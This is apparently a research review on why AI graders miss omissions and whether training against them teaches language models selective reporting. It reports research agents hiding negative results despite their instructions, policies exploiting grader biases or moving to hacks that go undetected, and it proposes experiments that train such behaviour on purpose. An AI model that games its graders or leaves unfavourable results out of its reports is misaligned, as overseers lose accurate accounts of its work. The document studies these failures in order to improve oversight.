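Two runs are a small sample, but chance alone probably doesn't explain why their results differ from the larger study's. If each agent had a 78.1% chance of concealing negative results, both would avoid it only about 5% of the time. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments, while Fei and colleagues also counted overclaiming and missing limitations. The working conditions differed too. Kirgis and colleagues' agents repeatedly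 sent drafts to AI reviewers, which criticized them heavily, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

### Drafts before and after review

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) provides more direct evidence that review can bring omitted results back. It reports five consecutive runs of one research agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The instructions required the agent to submit negative results and failures as they were. The agent also had to record its plans before running the experiments. A reviewer based on Claude Opus 5.5 then received the draft and the complete records, reran the analysis and compared the results with the plans.

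Two of the five drafts were selective despite the instructions. In one, on mapping small wetlands, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. The other was about whether numerical summaries of satellite images could help match wetlands with similar water patterns. The agent had planned control tests with scrambled summaries, which changed the results about as much as the real ones did. Before seeing any results, it had written a rule for qualifying its claim if this happened, but the abstract presented the improvement without applying the rule.

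The reviewer made 40 criticisms of the five drafts. The agent accepted 29 in full and 11 in part. It restored the planned conditions it had omitted, and it rewrote the main result of the satellite study to say that the summaries had not been shown to help. No one reviewed the final versions, so some omissions may have survived. Still, an agent can select favorable results even when its instructions forbid it, and it can report the rest when a reviewer points out what is missing.

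### Pipeline, published papers or graders?

Selective reports could have at least three causes, which need different remedies. The system around the model may select favorable results, the model may have learned selective reporting from published papers, or training against graders may have rewarded it.

Selection by the surrounding system has the best experimental support. When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores without changing the underlying models, the systems' choices changed. A developer could prevent this bias by hiding test scores from the reward function. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can also select results by submitting many AI-written papers for peer review and announcing only the ones that are accepted.

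But such selection can't easily explain why an agent would write down a fatal flaw and then keep its conclusion. Fei and colleagues' agents each wrote one final report per task, so there were no other finished reports to choose from, though the agents could still choose among experiments within a run.

Imitation of published papers is a plausible cause of the remaining selective reporting. Human researchers sometimes try many analyses and report the one that worked. Luo and colleagues compare their systems' choices to this practice, called p-hacking. Language models learn from many papers in their initial training, and those papers seldom describe every failed attempt. A model that imitates them could leave out failures even if no grader had ever rewarded it for doing so. None of these studies tested this explanation.

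Training against graders could make selective reporting more common if the graders read only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for projects that had chosen results by their test scores. With only the paper, it flagged 32% of the projects that had done this and 25% of those that hadn't. With the logs and code as well, it flagged 67% and 27%. In the earlier example, a fault gains 3 points and a flag loses 6. With those values, choosing results this way would raise the average score by about 2.6 points if the grader saw only the paper, and by 0.6 if it also saw the logs and code.

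That auditor was not used to train any model, however. Every agent in these studies ran on an already trained model, and none of the researchers varied the reward used to train it. Their results show that selective reporting occurs, but not that training against graders causes it. The shopping experiments compared models before and after training, but those assistants were answering customers, not writing up research.

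Researchers could run a similar comparison for research papers. They could take a model that has had only its initial training and give it complete sets of experimental results to write up, so that no other system selects the results. They could then train one copy against a grader that reads only the paper, and a second copy against a grader that also deducts points for each important result left out. Any selective reporting before this training would have to come from the initial training, which includes published papers. If the first copy then omitted more unfavorable results than the original model, and the second didn't, the likely cause would be that the first grader couldn't detect omissions.

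## Does showing the grader the missing material change what it rewards?

Showing a grader the missing material usually helps it catch more errors, but mostly in what the output contains. To catch an omission, the grader also has to look for what the output leaves out. When an AI auditor got the research agents' logs and code, it became much better at spotting results chosen by their test scores, but it had instructions to look for them. The clinical-note judges had the whole transcript and still missed most omissions.

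### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested whether a judge's information matters more than its ability. On seven public benchmarks, they changed only what they showed the judge. A "blind" judge received the output, sometimes with the question. An "informed" judge also received the material the output had to be consistent with, such as a source article or the user's instructions.

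In one case, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't provide enough information to tell, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The informed judge flagged the answer, while the blind judge found nothing wrong in three attempts because the answer looked suitably cautious.

The researchers also tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, switching judges changed the score by at most 0.022, even though the most expensive judge,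 Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving a judge the document raised its score by about 0.2.

All three authors work at the company Hosho. According to devops-actions (2026), a site that tracks software automation tools, Hosho publishes a tool that rates prompts for AI agents, so the authors may have a commercial interest in automated evaluation. They report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance, though no outside party can verify when they set it.

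### Having the source without noticing the gap

Most of the errors in these benchmarks were unsupported claims or unmet instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about omissions. The informed judge found 78% of unmet instructions, compared with 38% for the blind judge. An unmet instruction can resemble an omission, but the informed judge could use the instructions as a list of what to look for, and a source document doesn't specify which of its facts a summary must include.

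Two other results bear more directly on omissions. Seeing the source raised the share of errors the judge found by 39 percentage points on questions that required a complete list of answers and by 25 on questions that any one answer would satisfy, although the difference between these gains could be due to chance (p = 0.052). For translations from English into German and Russian, Kumar and colleagues predicted that seeing the original text would help most with omissions, but it lowered the share of all errors found by 7 to 11 percentage points. They suspect that the original drew the judge's attention to meaning in a language it handles less well.

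One of their methods for shortening the source could even hide omissions. For each claim in an answer, they kept only the three closest sentences in the source. These sentences made up 11% of the source but preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. The method suits unsupported claims because it selects sentences based on what the answer contains. If the answer omits a trial, it has no claim about that trial to match, so the trial's results could easily be in the 89% of the source that is left out.

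Extra material can also mislead a grader. When the researchers gave it a correct human-written summary alongside the source article, the share of accurate sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and the grader seemed to treat any difference from the human-written one as an error. A reference answer did help when each question had a single correct answer. A developer who wants to catch omissions therefore can't count on better judgments from adding a reference summary to the grader's prompt.

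### Acting on a blind judge's feedback

Kumar and colleagues also tested having a model revise its answers in response to a judge. They put the judge's comments in the model's prompt and left its parameters unchanged. They then scored the revised answers with automatic checks rather than another judge.

| After one round of revision | Instructions met | Questions answered correctly | Math problems solved |
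|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct verdict from the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Blind feedback made answers worse on instruction following and question answering. The decline in math was small enough to be due to chance. Blind feedback was clearly worse than no feedback only on instruction following, and in math the bare request to revise made answers worse than anything else did.

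The researchers repeated the process for three rounds on instruction following alone, using a smaller set of responses. The share of instructions met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after the first round, 70.6% after the second and 68.3% after the third.

In the instruction-following test, the blind judge didn't see the user's request at all, which is unusual in practice. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the request but not its rules about format, length and keywords. One round of its feedback still lowered the share of instructions met by 8 percentage points.

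False alarms caused much of the harm. In the first round, the model fixed 90 unmet instructions but broke 331 that it had already met, including 185 that the blind judge had wrongly flagged. A grader that flags possible omissions without seeing the evidence might cause similar harm by pushing a model to add limitations that don't exist.

Showing the judge the missing material didn't always improve its feedback. With Gemini as the informed judge, only instruction following clearly improved, whereas with Claude Haiku 4.5 all three tasks improved, by 6 to 16 percentage points. The judge's ability therefore matters as well as the information it has.

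Training might have a different effect, because it uses scores for many outputs instead of written comments on one. The revision results are a reason to be careful about acting on a blind judge's complaints, but they can't show whether training against an informed judge would make a policy disclose more.

### An opponent with the same evidence

Another approach is to have a second model supply what the first leaves out. In debate, two copies of a model argue for competing answers and a judge picks the winner. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, which is closer to ordinary training against a grader that sees only the output. A consultant arguing that the supplement in our example works could cite only the three favorable trials, but an opponent in a debate would have a reason to bring up the other two.

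In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared debate with consultancy using Llama-3-8B, a small model that is now old. The models argued about multiple-choice questions on short stories. They could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The researchers trained GPT-4 Turbo on human judgments to act as the judge, because the original model agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

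The reward was the judge's confidence in the model's side at the end of the exchange, regardless of which answer was correct. Even so, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters learned to win. Consultants also became more persuasive, but this did not make the judge more accurate.

To find out why debate helped, the researchers tested two versions of consultancy in which the judge considered a case for each answer. The table shows average accuracy across stages of training.

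| Method | What the judge considers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Seeing both sides' evidence, without any rebuttal, accounted for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, were as useful to the judge as two-round debates. This is encouraging for a grader that overlooks omissions, because the opponent may only need to present the missing evidence, not explain why leaving it out was misleading.

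By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, but this varied so much that the trend was barely significant. The debaters' success carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did, which suggests that consultants had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

Earlier evidence for debate was mixed. Arnesen and colleagues cite several negative results with human debaters, and an attempt to train models for debate that didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. They also note that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a benefit on reading questions but couldn't reproduce it on other types of tasks.

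Debate doesn't teach either model to give a complete account. Each debater is rewarded for winning, so its speech can still be selective, and only someone who reads both speeches gets a fuller account. Giving both sides equal time can also distort the evidence, as it did in Cao and Sun's example of the 9s and 4s. If one trial in fifty were unfavorable, a debate could make the evidence look evenly divided.

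### A penalty for a missing step

A developer who knows what an output must contain can directly penalize outputs that leave it out. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, did this for models that use tools, such as a store's order database. Each training task came with a list of the correct tool calls. If a task required a tool and the model answered without calling one, it received a reward of −0.5.

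Normally, a language-model judge scored the final answer from 0 to 1. An answer written without the call received the −0.5 penalty in place of that score, so good writing couldn't make up for the missing call. In a representative run, the share of outputs with no call fell from about 10–15% to almost zero by update 50. The penalty may not explain the whole drop, because correct calls also earned their own rewards.

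A single useless call would be enough to avoid the −0.5. The researchers therefore also compared the model's calls with the correct ones. One part of this score measures whether the model chose the right tools:

2 · (matching calls) / (calls made + calls required)

Suppose a question about a refund requires the model to look up both the order and the refund policy. If the model looks up only the order, this part of the score falls from 1 to 2/3.

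A model can complete every required step and still give an incomplete answer, as in one of Zhan and colleagues' examples. A customer asks whether an order can be refunded to the original payment method. The store accepts electronics returns within 30 days but gives only store credit for opened items, and this item is opened. The model makes both correct tool calls, then answers "Yes, it is within the 30-day return window". The stated reason is true, but the model leaves out the rule that makes the answer wrong. The penalty can't catch this omission, but the judge of the final answer can, because it is given the tool results and instructed to consider completeness.

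The penalty works only because the researchers knew the required calls before training. They acknowledge that their comparison may still undervalue other valid ways to complete a task. A developer who supplied the five supplement trials could similarly require a result from each one. But if the policy searched for trials itself, nobody would know in advance how many it would find or which would be unfavorable.

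Sometimes a developer can specify what kind of evidence is missing without knowing what it shows. For example, software could count the experiments in a research agent's log and penalize a report that gave a different number. This would expose unreported experiments, but the report could still be vague about those with unfavorable results.

### What each remedy requires

Remedies from earlier sections also depend on what the grader knows. The table compares them with the three above.

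| Remedy | What the grader needs | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the source | All the relevant material the policy had | Facts the grader doesn't think to look for |
| Fact-by-fact checking | The source and a way to tell which facts matter | Facts that never make it onto the list |
| Debate | The case from an opponent with the same evidence | Evidence that neither side finds or wants to use |
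| Penalty for a missing step | A list of required steps | Anything the policy leaves out after completing them |
| Feedback after the outcome | What happened to the user | Losses the user never discovers |
| Combined precision and coverage reward | A rubric that names the unfavorable evidence | Evidence the rubric's author didn't expect |

A policy could also get around several of these remedies by never collecting unfavorable evidence. If a coding assistant skips the hardest test, it has no failure from that test to report. Its summary wouldn't count as selective, but the user would be no better informed than if the assistant had hidden a failure. A penalty for missing steps could prevent this if the developer knew which tests the assistant should run.

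## Is neglect of omissions a separate problem or one case of a weak grader?

If graders miss omissions only because they are weak, developers can expect better graders to fix the problem. But if graders neglect omissions in particular, a better one might catch nearly every false claim and still reward policies for leaving things out. The evidence is mixed, partly because most of the experiments were designed for other purposes.

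### Three accounts of the same mistake

Wang, Hao and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum of three parts in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the output's true quality, B is the judge's bias toward or against certain features, and ε is random noise. The three accounts differ over which part lets omissions through:

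- **Noise:** the grader makes random errors that average out to zero, so it scores omissions too low about as often as too high.
- **Uniform leniency:** the grader gives faulty outputs too much credit, and it misses false claims and omissions equally often.
- **Omission neglect:** the grader misses omissions more often than equally serious false claims.

The earlier example, in which a fault adds 3 points but incurs a 6-point penalty if the grader catches it, shows why the difference matters. Suppose a lenient grader catches 40% of each fault, while a neglectful one catches 70% of false claims and 10% of omissions. If the two faults are equally common, both graders catch 40% overall, and a test that reports only overall accuracy won't distinguish them. A noisy grader subtracts the right penalty on average. The table applies Lambert's formula with β = 1 to a policy that starts with 60% complete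 outputs, 20% selective ones and 20% with a false claim.

| Grader | Average gain from a false claim | Average gain from an omission | Complete after training | False after training | Selective after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | −3.0 | −3.0 | 97% | 2% | 2% |
| Uniformly lenient | +0.6 | +0.6 | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Neglects omissions | −1.2 | +2.4 | 21% | 2% | 77% |

The accounts also make different predictions on four tests:

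| Test | Noise | Uniform leniency | Omission neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders of equal strength | No gap between the faults | No gap between the faults | More missed omissions |
| Stronger graders | All errors shrink | Both faults shrink at the same rate | The gap remains |
| Trained policies | No lasting drift | Both faults increase | Selective truth increases more than falsehood |
| Information or capability | Averaging repeated scores helps most | Either one helps equally with both faults | Knowing what to look for helps with omissions, and capability adds little |

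Noise is the weakest of the three. Asking a clinical judge eight times and combining the answers barely improved its detection of omissions, and policies carried almost none of a grader's arbitrary errors over to new questions. Weak verifiers also tend to err in one direction. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate verifiers on medical answers, the weakest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave undeserved credit in 37.1% of its decisions and withheld deserved credit in only 1.0%. If its mistakes were random, it would have given undeserved credit only a little over twice as often as it withheld deserved credit, even if seven in ten criteria were unmet. GPT-5's errors were much rarer and more balanced, at 4.4% and 3.0%. A weak verifier is therefore mostly lenient. The remaining question is whether it is equally lenient about everything.

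### The gap at equal strength

Tests on fixed texts suggest that neglect of omissions is a separate problem. The clinical judges were much better at catching added or altered facts than missing ones. Each judge graded both kinds of error, so differences in strength between judges can't explain the gap.

The judges probably didn't do worse on omissions just because those cases were built differently and so were harder. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, all the added and altered facts came from an earlier version of the benchmark, while the researchers built most of the omissions later. When they used only the omissions built in the same way as the added and altered facts, the gap for the best ordinary judge grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329.

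Uncertainty about which facts matter is a more serious alternative. Any false statement in a note is an error, but a missing fact is an error only if the note needed it. Two frontier models that graded the importance of the same clinical details agreed barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.177). In a separate comparison, two models that followed a written rubric reached a kappa of 0.662. The same team's audit of commercial scribes shows a similar difference between false statements and omissions, with its checking panel upholding 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions.

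Ryu and colleagues saw something similar when they chose a grader for training. The candidate graders agreed fairly well with stronger graders on whether a sentence was correct, but only moderately on whether it was necessary. Judging whether a sentence is necessary is different from noticing that something is missing, but both require a view of what a good answer should contain.

A judge that doesn't penalize a missing fact may therefore have detected the omission but rated it unimportant. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clinical judges also did poorly on omissions as serious as a missing drug allergy. But disagreement about which facts are essential probably makes the measured gap larger.

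### What happens as graders improve

The clinical study compared the judge's performance when it was and wasn't allowed to reason, using the same prompt and notes. With reasoning, its paired discrimination rose from 0.861 to 0.978 on added or altered facts and from 0.549 to 0.670 on omissions.

The difference between the two scores hardly changed, from 0.312 to 0.308, but the shortfall from a perfect score fell by 84% for added or altered facts and by only 27% for omissions. A uniformly lenient grader should have improved at about the same rate on both. Because the score for added or altered facts is already 0.978 and has almost no room to rise, still more reasoning could narrow the difference between the scores without making omissions any less of a problem.

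Giving a judge more reasoning also differs from using a more capable one. The gap appeared with a Gemini judge too, but that model couldn't run without reasoning, so the researchers changed both the model and the amount of reasoning at once.

In contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that a better rubric verifier reduces errors involving missing content about as much as other errors. Their strong verifier made about 86% fewer errors than their weak one, and about 71% of each verifier's errors involved missing or partly missing content.

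However, this comparison covers only ways of failing to meet a requirement and has no category for false statements, so it can't show whether errors about omissions shrink more slowly than errors about falsehoods. The rubric also listed what each answer should contain, which a judge in an open-ended review has to work out. Neglect of omissions could arise mainly at that earlier step. A better verifier would then reduce missed requirements at the normal rate, while a better open-ended judge would still fail to identify a missing trial.

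### What trained policies learn

The training results so far favor the view that graders miss omissions because they are generally unable to check outputs. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants made more false claims and also misled more often with true ones. In *OPD Before RL*, a policy increasingly claimed to have met the rubric while leaving out the required derivation, so the omission and the false claim appeared together.

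But omission neglect predicts a shift toward selective truth only if the grader catches false claims, which the shopping evaluator couldn't do.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows how penalizing one undesired behavior can lead to another that is harder to detect. Its training tasks reward both the intended behavior and a "hack", an undesired way of earning points. Without a penalty, policies learned to hack at a high rate, and in some settings all of their hacks were detectable. When the researchers penalized detectable hacks, policies learned to use undetectable ones at a high rate. Omissions could replace false claims in the same way, but only if they are harder for real graders to detect.

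Even a clear shift toward selective truth wouldn't prove omission neglect, because the policy's starting habits matter as well. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a small model on math problems against judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = (how often the policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

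They had added the worthless patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data because the original model almost never produced them. Of their 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The pattern the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

Models already leave things out, so training can reward omissions from the start. Suppose a policy starts with an omission in 20% of its outputs and a false claim in 5%, and a uniformly lenient grader accepts 60% of each. In a batch of 256 outputs, the grader would reward about 31 omissions and 8 false claims. The policy could become selective first even though the grader treats both faults alike. But how often the grader rewards a fault early in training predicts only what the policy exploits first. In several runs, a pattern that the grader accepted more often later overtook the one the policy had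 exploited first, so longer training shows the grader's own preferences more clearly.

Policies can also amplify a grader's preferences. For example, Yue and Vance found that Llama refused to name 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. If the same happens with omissions and false claims, a modest gap in how well a grader detects the two could have a large effect on what a policy writes.

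### Information, capability and a list of facts

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the best judge without the source document did worse than the weakest judge with it, so access to the source mattered more than capability. They explain this with the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory that no amount of processing can recover a distinction absent from the input. This limit applies to false claims as much as to omissions, and most of the errors in their tests were unsupported statements. Their result therefore supports the view that neglect of omissions is one case of a general inability to check outputs without the source.

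The clinical notes come closer to distinguishing the two explanations because every judge had the full transcript. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a list of facts from the transcript and a large reasoning budget, its paired discrimination on omissions reached 0.699. Judging each fact separately did better, at 0.786, without extra reasoning, and the checking itself cost about a third as much. Breaking up the task helped more than adding capability, as omission neglect predicts.

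The two sets of results are compatible. A grader without the source can't check much, so it looks equally lenient on false claims and omissions. The source helps mainly with checking claims the output makes, so a developer who supplies it could turn a generally weak grader into one that catches more false claims but still neglects omissions.

### Does a separate problem mean a separate remedy?

Under a practical definition, neglect of omissions is a separate problem if it needs its own fix, even if it happens only because the grader is weak in general.

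The clinical results meet that definition. On the full set of notes, the fact-checking pipeline did better than the best ordinary judge on omissions (0.795 against 0.634) but worse on added or altered facts (0.661 against 0.939). A cruder fact-by-fact method showed a similar pattern, scoring 0.809 on omissions and 0.712 on added or altered facts. If graders differed only in strength, a grader better at one task should also have been better at the other. The researchers conclude that the two faults need separate detectors, and they cite a 2026 system by Bedi and colleagues built on the same principle.

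This definition may be too broad. A wrong drug dose and an invented citation also need different checks, but that doesn't make them separate training problems. The pipeline's results could mean only that graders find what they are instructed to look for. And some remedies help with both faults, especially giving the grader the source.

The definition still helps a developer decide what to do next. If the grader can't see the source, the first step is to supply it. If the grader already has the source and catches most false claims, a list of facts to check is likely to help more with omissions than a more capable model would. Neither definition can settle how much neglect of omissions changes a policy during training.

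### An experiment to separate the accounts

Existing studies already contain most of what a direct test would need. Yue and Vance changed a grader's verdicts by hand and trained policies that were otherwise matched, but they studied refusals to answer, not withheld evidence. Ryu and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the starting model and questions the same, but their rubrics didn't track unfavorable evidence. They also describe a 2025 study in which Jhaveri and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes. Its reward combined two measures, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported and the share of the conversation's claims that the note included. Removing the second measure would produce a grader that ignores omissions.

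The experiment needs a task that rewards hiding unfavorable evidence. For example, the policy could receive ten test results for a program, including several failures, and write a report on the program. The grader would score how good the program appears to be, so the policy could gain by omitting a failure or reporting it as a pass. The researchers would keep the full results for every report and use them to count false claims and omissions separately. They would also count open refusals, so that a policy that reported nothing wouldn't appear honest.

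They would then train copies of the same policy against graders with hand-set detection rates. The task, length limit, amount of training and size of each penalty would stay the same. The predicted shares in the table use the same starting policy and points as before.

| Grader | False claims caught | Omissions caught | Complete after training | False after training | Selective after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
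| Attentive | 70% | 70% | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| Neglects omissions | 70% | 10% | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| Neglects false claims | 10% | 70% | 21% | 77% | 2% |
| Uniformly lenient | 40% | 40% | 45% | 27% | 27% |

The attentive grader and the one that neglects omissions differ only in whether they notice omissions, so comparing them isolates the effect of noticing. The grader that neglects false claims tests whether policies learn to omit more easily than they learn to lie. If selective outputs increased much more under the grader that neglects omissions than false outputs did under the grader that neglects false claims, the policy's own tendencies would be part of the cause. A fifth grader could add random errors to the attentive grader's scores to test the noise account.

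These runs would show how each kind of grader changes a policy, but not which kind real graders are. To find that out, the researchers would also train a copy of the policy against an ordinary language-model judge and see which of the other policies it came to resemble. They could repeat this with a stronger judge, a judge that sees all ten results, and one that checks a list of them, which would also cover the second and fourth tests. All the policies should also write reports on unfamiliar kinds of software, to show whether they had learned a general habit.

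The faults should be about equally common at the start of training. Otherwise, Lyu and colleagues' results suggest, the policy might learn the more common one first, regardless of the grader's weakness.

### How CHERRL could host it

Wang and colleagues built a training environment, CHERRL, that already lets researchers add a known bias to a judge. It scores each output with a clean judge and adds a bonus when a second judge detects a chosen feature:

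J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus. The policy trains on the combined score, but the environment records the two parts separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts to optimize for the bonus instead of quality.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with four biases on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions. Outputs with the rewarded feature received a bonus of 0.5. The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had noticeably raised the average score and the feature had become common among top-scoring outputs.

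| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of exploitation, instructions | Start of exploitation, health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Polite or reassuring tone | None | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A set three-part format | Step 301 | None |

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the added bias. The researchers suspect that the features rewarded in the other two runs were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in time. Some of the exploitation lowered performance. On HealthBench, the policy rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias.

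Policies were quicker to exploit features that tended to accompany good answers early in training. They took more than 450 steps to exploit self-praise, which was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, but fewer than 120 to exploit three features that were about equally common in both. The comparison rests on only six runs, but it suggests that a policy might quickly learn to omit unfavorable trials if the clearest early summaries also leave them out.

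None of the four biases concerns missing content, so CHERRL would need changes. The second judge would have to receive the evidence log, because it can't detect an omitted failure from the report alone. Suppose the clean judge deducts 0.4 for leaving out an important failure. A bonus of 0.4 for the same omission would cancel the deduction, so the omission would not affect the combined score. A smaller bonus would produce partial neglect, and a larger one would reward the omission, which is a different problem. The same method could cancel the penalty for false claims.

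Exploitation also begins sooner when the bonus is larger. In the health task that rewarded particular phrases, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. A short run with a weak bias could therefore end before exploitation begins.

The clean judge needs checking too, because it is also a language model. Its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close agreement, but the researchers used the same rubrics, so they could have overlooked the same omissions as the judge. Comparing each output with the saved test results and counting the failures it omits would avoid this problem.

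CHERRL also includes an AI agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without access to the hidden bias. The better of its two versions estimated when exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. It compares early and late outputs to find a pattern that has become more common, such as answers that end by telling the user to "feel free" to ask more questions. An omitted test failure leaves no such phrase, so the agent would also need the saved test results to detect it.
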